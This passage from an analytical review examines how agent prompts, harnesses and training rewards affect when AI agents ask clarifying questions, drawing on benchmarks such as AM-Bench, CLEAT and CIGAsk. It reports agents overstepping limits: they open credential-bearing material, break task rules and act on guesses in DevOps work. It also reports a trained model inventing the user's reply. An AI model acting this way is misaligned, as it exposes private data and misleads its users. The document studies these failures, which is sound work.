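The effect on discrimination is also unclear, because the test had no complete tasks. The benign tasks are the closest substitute, since agents can usually infer what is missing from them. With a waiting user, the agent asked 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical tasks and, judging by the totals, about 0.78 on the others. With a busy user, it asked 0.22 on benign tasks and about 0.46 on the others. The difference is roughly 0.2 questions in both cases, so the notes may mainly have changed the agent's willingness to ask. But the two comparisons group the tasks differently, and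 many users would welcome a question on some of the benign tasks.

The figure of 186 questions without a note is also uncertain. In their main results, Pu and colleagues report that the agent asked in 73 percent of trials under the same instructions, which would make about 243 questions. Their analysis of faulty questions covers only 167 trials, which fits 186. If 243 is correct, telling the agent that the user was available made no difference to how often it asked.

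### Making the agent plan first

Pu and colleagues also compared four ways of organizing an agent's work, using GPT-5.2 (also since replaced by newer models) on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. In CodeAct, their default, the agent acts by writing and running code. ReAct adds a written thought before each action, Reflexion has the agent assess its work after acting, and Plan & Execute has it write a plan before starting. The table shows how often the agent asked at least one question.

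| Planning style | Outcome-critical tasks | Divergent tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| ReAct | 68% | 74% | 61% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 72% | 55% |
| Plan & Execute | 77% | 79% | 88% |

Compared with CodeAct, Plan & Execute raised the asking rate by only 3 points on outcome-critical tasks but by 30 points on benign ones. If benign tasks count as complete and outcome-critical ones as incomplete, discrimination fell from 16 points to −11. Pu and colleagues suggest that explicit planning exposes more uncertainty, but it seems to have made the agent both more willing to ask and worse at choosing when. This may be because the agent has to name files and values in its plan before it has looked for them, so it asks about gaps that it would otherwise have filled by searching.

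The extra questions had no visible benefit. When a user was available, the agent solved 37.3 percent of all tasks with Plan & Execute and 40.3 percent with CodeAct.

This evidence comes from very few tasks. The percentages for benign tasks are consistent with 11 tasks attempted three times each, although the paper lists 15. If so, the agent asked in 29 of 33 attempts with Plan & Execute and 19 of 33 with CodeAct, and a few tasks could account for the difference. The overall rates are also uncertain. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 with CodeAct asked in 73 percent of attempts in this comparison but 87 percent in its main results, although the success rates are identical in both. That 14-point discrepancy is larger than the difference between any two planning styles, whose overall rates ranged from 68 to 80 percent.

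### Scoring doubt before deciding

Another kind of prompt makes the agent rate its uncertainty numerically. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent scores each request before acting. A score of 0 means the request allows only one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about a choice the request leaves open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask whenever its score reaches a threshold, θ.

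This design separates willingness from discrimination. The threshold controls how readily the agent asks, while its ability to tell incomplete tasks from complete ones depends on the scores. Suppose an agent gives these scores to ten tasks of each kind:

| Score | Complete tasks | Incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 |

With the threshold θ at 0.5, the agent asks on eight incomplete tasks and two complete ones. Raising θ to 0.8 removes both unnecessary questions but also three necessary ones. Lowering it to 0.3 adds two unnecessary questions and no necessary ones. At any threshold low enough for the agent to ask on the two incomplete tasks that scored 0.2, it would also ask on four complete ones. To do better, the agent would need more accurate scores.

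A developer who records the scores can also calculate both error rates at every threshold from a single set of first decisions.

### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

A coding agent that has to both find gaps in a request and finish the job may concentrate on finishing. Edwards and Schuster (2026) argue in *Ask or Assume?* that current agents are largely optimized to work alone, so they built a multi-agent system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness on incomplete versions of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 69.4 percent of them, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent.

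If the evaluation used all 500 issues, the system solved 41 more than the single agent, and that difference is probably not due to chance. But we can't tell from the success rate whether the system asked more selectively.

Edwards and Schuster describe the system as well calibrated because it asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. As with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, that pattern doesn't show which questions were needed. The researchers also compare their system with agents that received complete issues, but only by the number of issues solved. Without a rate of unnecessary questions, the comparison doesn't show whether separating the two jobs changed willingness, discrimination or both.

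A later test with other models was less favourable to Edwards and Schuster's approach. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach and direct prompting both often miss necessary questions. The test gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the programming problems from ClarifyCodeBench and allowed each method five questions.

The paper's method first collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the code behaves. Collecting many questions should reduce the number missed, and filtering them should reduce unnecessary ones. The method had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with all four models. It also found more of the gaps than Claude Code and OpenHands when all three used the same model. As with Ask-F1, though, a high score doesn't show that the method avoids asking questions when a problem is complete.

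### The same model in four harnesses

Huang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of harnesses. For AM-Bench, published in October 2026, they adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it has to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with the goal missing, it gets only the file's location.

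The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, totaling 20,160 runs. Each run had a 300-second limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions. GPT-5.5 identified the runs in which an agent explicitly asked for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels.

Averaged over the five models, agents asked on 26.6 percent of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness, but on only 10.7 percent in Codex, 9.5 percent in NanoBot and 8.5 percent in OpenClaw. The rates for individual models show that NullClaw's effect was far from uniform:

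| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked about 16 times as often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked almost twice as often in OpenClaw. A developer who tested only DeepSeek V4 Pro might choose NullClaw to get more questions, then switch to GPT-5.6 Sol and get fewer than in OpenClaw. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

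The finding that asking varies more across harnesses than across models also depends on NullClaw. With all four harnesses, the standard deviation of the average asking rate was 7.4 points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Without NullClaw, it was 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models.

NullClaw made agents ask more often, and it also made them better at distinguishing incomplete tasks from complete ones. Agents in NullClaw asked 17.0 percentage points more often than the average of the other three harnesses on incomplete tasks, but only 6.3 points more often on complete ones. Their willingness to ask was therefore about 11.7 points higher and their discrimination about 10.7 points higher. They also interrupted users with more unnecessary questions, at an average rate that must have been at least 6.3 percent.

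Huang and colleagues' experiment can't show which part of NullClaw caused this, because the harnesses differ in many ways. They ran NullClaw with its memory off and confined the agent to its workspace and certain Python commands. They ran Codex in non-interactive mode and bypassed its requests for approval. Tighter limits might give an agent more reason to ask, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol asked more in OpenClaw. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one setting at a time. Trinh and colleagues conclude that knowing when to ask a person is now a property of the whole agent, not just the model.

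### Estimating what an answer would have achieved

Huang and colleagues estimate how much clarification would have helped even though no agent received an answer. For each run in which an agent asked, they substitute the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question keep their actual result. For a single run,

estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

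*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the success rate over the three matching complete runs. If an agent asks what to do with the file and then stops, its run counts as two thirds of a success when the same model and harness succeeded in two of the three complete runs.

Success requires the agent to finish the task and obey all the constraints in its complete version. The complete tasks had a success rate of 76.5 percent. The incomplete ones had these results:

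| What is wrong with the request | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. This fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that a gap is harder to notice when the wording is vague than when the detail is omitted. As a result, agents succeeded less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but the estimates show the opposite.

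The method lets Huang and colleagues compare systems without choosing a particular simulated user, whose replies might suit one agent's questions better than another's. But it assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing, whatever the agent asked, so "Please specify" earns as much credit as a precise question about the company, the output folder and the file format. It also assumes that the agent then works as well as if it had received the complete task at the start. It doesn't count the time the exchange takes or any rule the agent broke before asking.

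These assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the complete versions of Pu and colleagues' MCP-Atlas tasks, but only 78 percent of the incomplete ones when it could question a simulated user. Gulati and colleagues found that late answers can lose much of their value, which also suggests the estimates are too high, at least for goals.

The estimates also change which harness looks best. Without clarification, success on incomplete tasks averaged 22.2 percent in Codex and 19.9 percent in NullClaw. With the estimated benefit of clarification, the averages rise to 29.6 percent in Codex and 36.0 percent in NullClaw. A developer might therefore prefer NullClaw if users are always available and Codex if agents run overnight.

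### Why missing constraints drew so little benefit

The estimated gain for missing constraints is small mainly because agents rarely asked about them. In the few runs where they did ask, an answer could have helped, because the same systems had succeeded about 65 percent of the time when given the complete task. But those runs covered only 4.2 percent of the failures that complete information could have prevented, compared with 37.0 percent for missing goals.

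Agents tend to stop when the goal is missing, because they don't know what to produce, but a missing constraint doesn't keep them from finishing. They finished 77.5 percent of the tasks with a missing constraint, compared with 77.0 percent of the complete tasks. Every finished run with a missing constraint broke a rule from the complete version.

Some of these violations are weak evidence of poor judgement by the agents. In the meeting task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data or credentials. The version with the constraint missing removes both the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet still fails, even though it had permission to use the material, saw no sign of a restriction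 and so had no apparent reason to ask. The zero success rate partly reflects this design.

The ambiguous version forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the final submission. This is a fairer test, because an attentive agent could notice the conflict and ask whether it may open the packet. Across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, agents asked in only 5.8 percent of runs and broke a rule in 53.4 percent.

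Agents may also pay too little attention to the damage a wrong guess could do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on incomplete instructions for DevOps work, which includes running and deploying software. Whether the agents overstepped their instructions depended only weakly on cues about how much an action could affect. An agent that weighed the loss from a wrong guess should have become more careful as the possible damage grew.

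Huang and colleagues advise users to state permissions and restrictions first, because agents rarely ask about them. For the overnight job, the manager would state which customer records the agent may open and whether it may mail the letters without approval. Unlike a wrong ranking, which can be fixed with another list, a letter that discloses a customer's private data can't be taken back.

### What a reported asking rate must state

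GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of Pu and colleagues' MCP-Atlas trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 13.2 percent of Huang and colleagues' incomplete runs. The tasks and almost everything around the model differed between the two studies, so the gap doesn't establish that the newer model asks far fewer questions.

A report should therefore give the full prompt. Pu and colleagues told agents that critical information might be missing and that a grader would look for exact answers, both of which encourage questions. The task requests that Huang and colleagues print don't invite questions. The report should also name the harness, with its version and settings, and give results for each combination of model and harness, because the same model's results can vary widely between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.2 percent, with a range from 9.6 to 19.4 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 18.2 percent,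 with a range from 3.0 to 47.3 percent.

Readers also need to know how the agent could ask and whether it got an answer. Pu and colleagues gave the agent a dedicated tool for asking, counted the calls to it and had a simulated user answer. Huang and colleagues counted explicit requests in the record of each run and never replied. Without replies, an experiment can measure whether an agent asks at all, but not whether it would ask a second question after hearing the answer to the first.

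An agent can stop without asking anything, so its measured rate of asking depends on what counts as asking. Ji and colleagues separate requests for clarification from refusals, deferred actions and empty outputs. In AM-Bench, GLM-5.3 in Codex left the task unfinished without breaking a rule in 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal. It asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs. Counting all 112 as asking would have roughly doubled its measured rate.

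A time limit can also lower the measured asking rate, because an agent that runs out of time before asking is counted as one that chose not to ask. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time before finishing the task in 17.5 percent of its runs with incomplete requests, compared with 0.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The five-minute limit may therefore have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's asking rate, but it can hardly have affected GPT-5.6 Luna's. Reporting when agents asked each question and how many runs timed out would show how much the limit matters.

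Evaluators also have to test agents on complete requests, using the same prompt, harness, question tool and time limit, and report the rate of asking separately for complete and incomplete requests.

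## Training agents to ask when needed

Prompts and harnesses can only bring out or suppress a model's existing tendency to ask. That tendency comes from training, and the usual training methods do little to encourage asking.

### How training discourages questions

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways this could lead models to ask too few questions. Raters usually judge a single reply, so they prefer an answer that looks helpful to a question whose benefit comes a turn later. They also have to guess what the user wanted and may approve of an assumption the user would have rejected.

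Suppose a rater judges only the agent's first reply to "List our top customers", giving 1 point for a list ranked the way the manager wants and 0 for anything else. If the agent guesses the ranking correctly half the time, proceeding earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 0. If the rater also saw the next exchange and took off 0.1 for the interruption, asking would earn 0.9. When the request already says how to rank the customers, proceeding would earn 1 and asking would still earn 0.9, so this rater would teach the model to ask only when the request doesn't specify the ranking.

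Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that more than 23 percent lacked something important. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, usually answered directly no matter how much was missing. This fits their explanation, which they call a conjecture because they didn't retrain a model on different ratings. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) came closer to testing it in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They trained models on preferences that took a simulated next exchange into account, and these models did better at question answering than models trained on single replies.

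Looking ahead doesn't always help much, though. *CLEAT* includes a comparison with CollabLLM, a 2025 method that also rewards a reply for what happens in later turns. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly judged whether an instruction in the IN3 dataset needed a question 65.7 percent of the time. Training with CollabLLM raised that to 67.9 percent.

Rewards for completed tasks have a similar weakness. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement earns as much as one that asks. On fully specified tasks, which make up most agent benchmarks, asking can't raise the reward. Even when Qwen3-4B was trained on incomplete tasks with a simulated user it could ask, rewarding only task outcomes left its judgement score on IN3 at 66.1 percent, about where it started.

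Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to ask questions if the model rarely asks them to begin with. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the choices in the above-average attempts more likely. If no attempt contains a question, comparing them can't show whether asking would have helped. Qwen3.5-27B asked 1.6 percent of the time on one set of vague queries. At that rate, there is a 92 percent chance that none of five attempts contains a question.

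Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good questions, has had mixed results. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, which introduced the training method CIGAsk, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions, but the model then never asked any on their main test. Fine-tuning worked much better in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where an agent has to work out which object a user means. The fine-tuned model answered after the right number of questions in 89.1 percent of the conversations that needed two questions and 66.7 percent of those that needed three.

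### Rewarding each useful question

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, on tasks from HiL-Bench. They rewarded each question separately because Ask-F1 gives one number per task and doesn't show which questions helped. The agent receives 0.3 for each question that addresses an unresolved blocker and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also receives a reward equal to the share of blockers it found.

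On a task with four blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25, or 0.55. If a question has a probability *q* of doing so, it raises the expected reward when

0.55*q* > 0.1(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 15 percent. The table compares this reward with Ask-F1 for five invented agents on such a task.

| Blockers found | Irrelevant questions | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
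| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 4 | 30 | −0.8 | 21% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 100% |

An agent that floods the user with questions does worse than one that asks nothing. But an agent that asks 14 questions and finds all four blockers gets a slightly higher reward than one that asks two questions and finds two blockers, even though the first agent's Ask-F1 is much lower. This may be reasonable in HiL-Bench, where an agent can hardly pass without every answer, but it would be less reasonable if two answers were enough for a usable result.

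The reward also removes a loophole in Ask-F1 by lowering the score when the agent repeats a question that has already worked. To keep the agent from avoiding questions, Trinh and colleagues set the final reward to zero when it finds no blockers. This safeguard has no effect, because the share of blockers found would be zero in that case anyway.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. On the kind of task it had practised, each version asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers and passed more tasks. The published reward formula doesn't reward passing a task, so the higher pass rates presumably came from the answers the agents got to their questions. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, but by less.

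Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than learning rules specific to databases or code. The evidence is fairly weak. The paper charts the improvements without giving the numbers, and each of the 30 test tasks changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

Besides uncertainty, the two kinds of task share the same tool for asking and the same judge, which rejects broad questions, and both have several blockers per task. A model that learned to ask several narrow questions on every task would resolve more blockers in both, and a larger share of its questions would be relevant. Tasks that need no clarification would show whether the model had learned to ask only when needed, but Trinh and colleagues used none in training or testing.

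### What happens without complete tasks

Suppose a model learns to begin every task with a question, and half the time that question addresses one of four blockers. The average reward for asking is 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.225. Training can penalize the model for asking the wrong question but never for asking when no question was needed, so a model trained to stop under-asking could start over-asking.

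The reward itself isn't to blame. On a complete task, every question would lose 0.1 and silence would earn 0, so adding complete tasks to the training set would give the model a reason to hold back. How strong a reason depends on the mix. If a share *s* of tasks is incomplete, the habitual question earns

0.225*s* − 0.1(1 − *s*),

which is positive when *s* is above 31 percent. With half the tasks incomplete, the habit still earns 0.06 per task. A model that asks the same question only on incomplete tasks earns 0.11, so training would favour it, provided the model can tell the two kinds apart. If it can't, it does better to ask every time. It would then carry the habit into products where perhaps one request in ten needs a question.

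The model CLARITI has the same limitation, since all it does is write questions about incomplete software issues. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, avoids this by first training a controller on labelled examples to decide whether to answer or ask. Reinforcement learning then improves only the wording of the clarifying questions, so rewarding good questions can't make the system ask more often.

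Its reward for wording has a different weakness, because a question could get the highest score on part of it and still fail to get the missing information. That part is 0.3 for a question that both follows a typical clarifying pattern and contains a keyword linked to the type of ambiguity, 0.1 for one that does only one of these, and −0.1 for one that does neither.

### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

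CIGAsk, published in September 2026, trains one model to make both decisions and includes complete queries in the training. Its main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables and text, and roughly 16 percent of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019.

A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only restated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly. To reward the second kind of question, Li and colleagues measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

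gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 60 percent, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so this question earns 0.33. Deng and colleagues' earlier reward measured the change in probability of the user's whole goal instead. With CIGAsk, a question that reveals a preferred file format earns nothing if the reply makes the correct answer no more likely.

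A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities. When Li and colleagues instead used the model in training to score its own questions, the scores changed as the model learned, and it ended up asking questions on only 23 percent of ambiguous queries.

The gain says nothing about attempts in which the model doesn't ask. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on the ambiguity label:

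| | The model asks | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous query** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear query** | −0.3 | 0 |

Answering directly instead of asking loses 0.6 on an ambiguous query, while asking instead of answering directly loses 0.3 on a clear one. The bonus thus treats a missed question as twice as bad as an unnecessary one. A model that maximized the bonus alone would ask whenever it thought a query had more than a one in three chance of being ambiguous. (Training then rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so the threshold it actually learns may differ.)

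The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer.

| Method | Missed-question rate | Unnecessary-question rate | Discrimination | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Always asks first | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.18 |
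| Prompt that lets it choose | 67% | 41% | −8 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 91% | 4% | 5 | 0.68 |
| Adding the gain | 83% | 4% | 14 | 0.74 |
| Adding the bonus | 24% | 17% | 60 | 0.74 |
| Adding both (CIGAsk) | 13% | 26% | 61 | 0.80 |

The model's ability to tell when to ask comes almost entirely from the bonus. Without it, the model still missed more than four fifths of the necessary questions, and it more often failed to ask the user a proper question. Sometimes it wrote the question and then made up the user's reply.

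Li and colleagues say the gain mainly makes questions more useful rather than more frequent. But adding it to the bonus raised the share of queries on which the model asked a question, by 11 percentage points for ambiguous queries and 9 for clear ones. The answer score rose by 0.05, with about 10 more interruptions per 100 typical PACIFIC queries.

Over-asking remains a problem even with the full method. Of every 100 queries, about 16 are ambiguous, and the model asks a question on 14 of them. It also asks on 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 60 percent of its questions are unnecessary. The same method worked much better with another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked on 81 percent of ambiguous queries and only 3 percent of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.77. By the same calculation, about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary. With a competing method, SGP, Gemma reportedly asked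 on 43 percent of ambiguous queries and 21 percent of clear ones, although under a different test procedure.

Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *When to Ask, When to Answer* shows how much results can depend on the run. In one of its GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the conversations that needed two or three.

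BACE, another method in the same paper, was far more consistent. Its five runs agreed on 2,481 of 2,483 test conversations, and in over 99 percent of decisions the model asked if, and only if, more than one candidate object remained. This is the ideal rule Stoisser and colleagues defined, but an agent can follow it this closely only where it can keep track of the possible readings of a request.

### Comparing a question with going ahead

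A successful task doesn't prove that the agent's question helped, because the agent might have succeeded without it. CLEAT, published in October 2026, therefore runs the rest of the task both ways:

1. At some point in a conversation, a fixed model lists up to six details that may be missing.
2. The agent finishes the task twice without a prescribed question, though it may still ask one of its own.
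3. It finishes the task twice more after a question about one listed detail, and once after a question about another.
4. The average score after a question, minus the average score without it, is that question's estimated value.
5. A small controller learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the same runs.
6. The process repeats with new conversations, because a question can become more or less valuable as the agent improves.

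Suppose the manager's agent succeeds in one of two runs without asking about the ranking and in both runs after asking. The question's estimated value is the difference in success rates, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With only two runs of each kind, such estimates are very noisy. If every run had a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the difference would also be 0.5. The controller has to average out this noise over many conversations.

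CLEAT always includes a question in some runs, so the model can't end up never asking and therefore never learning whether asking helps. In use, the controller asks about the detail with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero; otherwise, it leaves the task to the agent.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on IN3, averaged over three runs. Recovery is the share of missing details the agent obtained, weighted by the importance that *Tell Me More!* assigned to each.

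| Method | Correct decision to ask or proceed | Missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Untrained, with the list of details | 66.2% | 55.1% |
| GRPO on task outcomes | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| GRPO, with the list of details | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT, without guided choice of questions in training | 79.0% | 64.5% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

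The list of possible gaps explains little of the improvement, since it hardly helped the untrained model. Comparing runs with and without a question helped more, and letting the controller choose which questions to try in training added another 5 points. Without the controller's guidance, CLEAT did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, whose accuracy varied by about 5 points between runs. Training with Deng and colleagues' reward for information about the user's goal reached 66.7 percent.

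The researchers also tested the trained agent without its controller on other benchmarks. Its travel planning score fell from 63.7 to 59.5 percent but stayed well above the best competing method's 50.5 percent, so the agent itself had improved. Its airline customer service score fell from 35.0 to 28.9 percent, below the best competitor's. Choosing training questions by how much they reveal, instead of by their effect on the task, lowered the airline score to 23.3 percent. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to finish the task.

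#### How often CLEAT asks unnecessarily

CLEAT asked on 85.6 percent of the vague IN3 instructions and made the right decision on 83.95 percent of all instructions. Together, these figures give its unnecessary-question rate if the share of vague instructions is known. For a share *v*,

0.8395 = 0.856*v* + (1 − *U*)(1 − *v*).

The paper doesn't state *v*. *U* is 18 percent if half the test instructions are vague and 31 percent if 90 percent are. In the second case, an agent that asked every time would score 90 percent, more than CLEAT. The accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of complete instructions.

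CLEAT's training also discourages needless questions less than its method might suggest. On IN3, the training reward counts only whether the agent meets the requirements and answers correctly, so a needless question that does no harm has a value of about zero, and a small error in the controller's prediction is enough to trigger it. The model that lists missing details is instructed to write "NONE" if nothing is missing, so avoiding needless questions may depend largely on that model. Subtracting even a small fixed amount from the reward for each question would make small prediction errors less likely to trigger needless ones.

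### New domains, real users and larger models

The trained models keep some of their skill on unfamiliar tasks, but the tests are better at measuring whether they ask questions than whether they avoid unnecessary ones. CLEAT left two environments out of training. In one, a game of twenty questions, the trained model scored 57.7 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the untrained model and 54.9 percent for the best competitor. This game gives an agent little opportunity to over-ask, because it has to ask questions to identify the hidden object.

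Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen. The model asked for clarification on 5.6 percent of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4 percent from NQ Open, and when it had to answer directly, it did as well as before training. They take the low rates as a sign that it doesn't over-ask. But NQ Open comes from the same collection as AmbigNQ, another of their datasets, in which 79 percent of the training questions are ambiguous, so the low rate on NQ Open could also mean that the model often failed to ask when it needed to.

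No published study has tested any of these methods with real users. CIGAsk uses a simulated user that has a precise intent, replies in under 20 words and objects to vague questions. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 3B as the simulated user, its replies often contradicted the intent it was given. For example, one reply gave the period as "Fiscal Year 2019" when the intended period was the first to the second quarter. In a check of eight such conversations, only one reply matched the intent. The model trained with Qwen2.5 3B as the simulated user missed 54 percent of the necessary questions, compared with 13 percent with GPT-4o.

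Real users also change their minds and misremember, so training on their replies could teach a model that asking doesn't help. A company could run CLEAT's repeated comparisons with simulated users before release, but it couldn't repeat them with a real manager who has already answered the question.

Larger models may also benefit less from this training. CIGAsk's tests cover models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and CLEAT's cover 1.7 to 8 billion, far smaller than the models in leading commercial agents. On AskMind, a test with missing information, CLEAT raised accuracy over the untrained model by 5.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 9.7 at 4 billion and 4.6 at 8 billion, with no clear trend by model size.

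Model size alone makes little difference to how well a model decides when to ask, at least between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Without extra training, Qwen3-14B judged 70.1 percent of IN3 instructions correctly, only 4 points more than the 4-billion-parameter model and 14 points less than that smaller model after training with CLEAT. Some commercial models can already tell complete tasks from incomplete ones when given suitable instructions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Stoisser and colleagues' tests. For such a model, training may be more useful for adjusting how readily it asks than for improving its ability to spot gaps.

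## Clarification in coding and research products

Training and prompts affect how readily a model asks for clarification, but a product's developer also decides whether the agent can ask, when it can ask, and what happens if nobody answers. Current products use four designs: the agent asks questions before it starts, shows a plan and waits for approval, stops to ask during the work, or makes assumptions and carries on. Coding products often offer several of these as separate modes, so the number of questions depends partly on which mode the user picks.

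### Asking during the work

In Claude Code, the agent can call the AskUserQuestion tool at any point. In documentation that postdates version 2.1.207, Anthropic describes it as a tool for tasks with several valid approaches. Each call contains one to four questions, each with two to four answer options. The agent then waits indefinitely for an answer. A developer can also let the program shut down and resume from the saved session later. If the manager's agent asks about the ranking overnight, it keeps its work but makes no progress until the manager answers.

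The tool was Anthropic's third attempt at a better way for the agent to ask questions. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026), a member of the Claude Code team explains that answering questions in plain text seemed to take too long. The team first had the agent submit questions with its plan, but it was unclear what should happen if an answer contradicted the plan. The team then tried a special text format for questions, but the agent sometimes added sentences or left out options.

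Ready-made options make a question quicker to answer, so more questions become worth asking. They also encourage the agent to ask specific questions such as "Revenue or orders?" instead of "Could you tell me more?" But the manager may want to rank by profit, which isn't on the list. Anthropic relies on the developer's application to add an "Other" field. The team found that the agent called the tool readily and that the questions worked well, but it published no rates, so it is unclear whether easier asking also led to more unnecessary questions.

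Subagents, which the main agent starts for parts of a job, can't use the tool. If a subagent discovers that the company has two definitions of "top", the manager hears about it only if the subagent reports it to the main agent and the main agent asks.

### Planning before the work

Codex and Cursor ask most of their questions in a planning mode. OpenAI's *Best practices*, as of May 2026, says that in Plan mode, Codex gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan before it writes code. A user with only a rough idea can also ask Codex to interview them first. In Cursor's *Plan Mode* (August 2026), the agent asks questions, researches the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before clicking a button to start the work.

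Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar mode for the company's command-line coding tool. One of Google's examples of a useful question is where to find a hidden configuration file. An agent with access to the files should usually search for it before asking.

Outside Plan mode, Codex may have no tool for asking questions. A change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a third party's copy of the Codex source code, restricts the tool to Plan mode and adds a note to the default instructions that the tool is unavailable. OpenAI may have changed this since. Without the tool, the agent can still end its turn with a question in plain text. Access to a planning mode can depend on where the user starts the agent. According to a reply in a Cursor forum thread on *Linear integration*, Plan Mode worked for cloud agents started inside Cursor but not for those started from its website.

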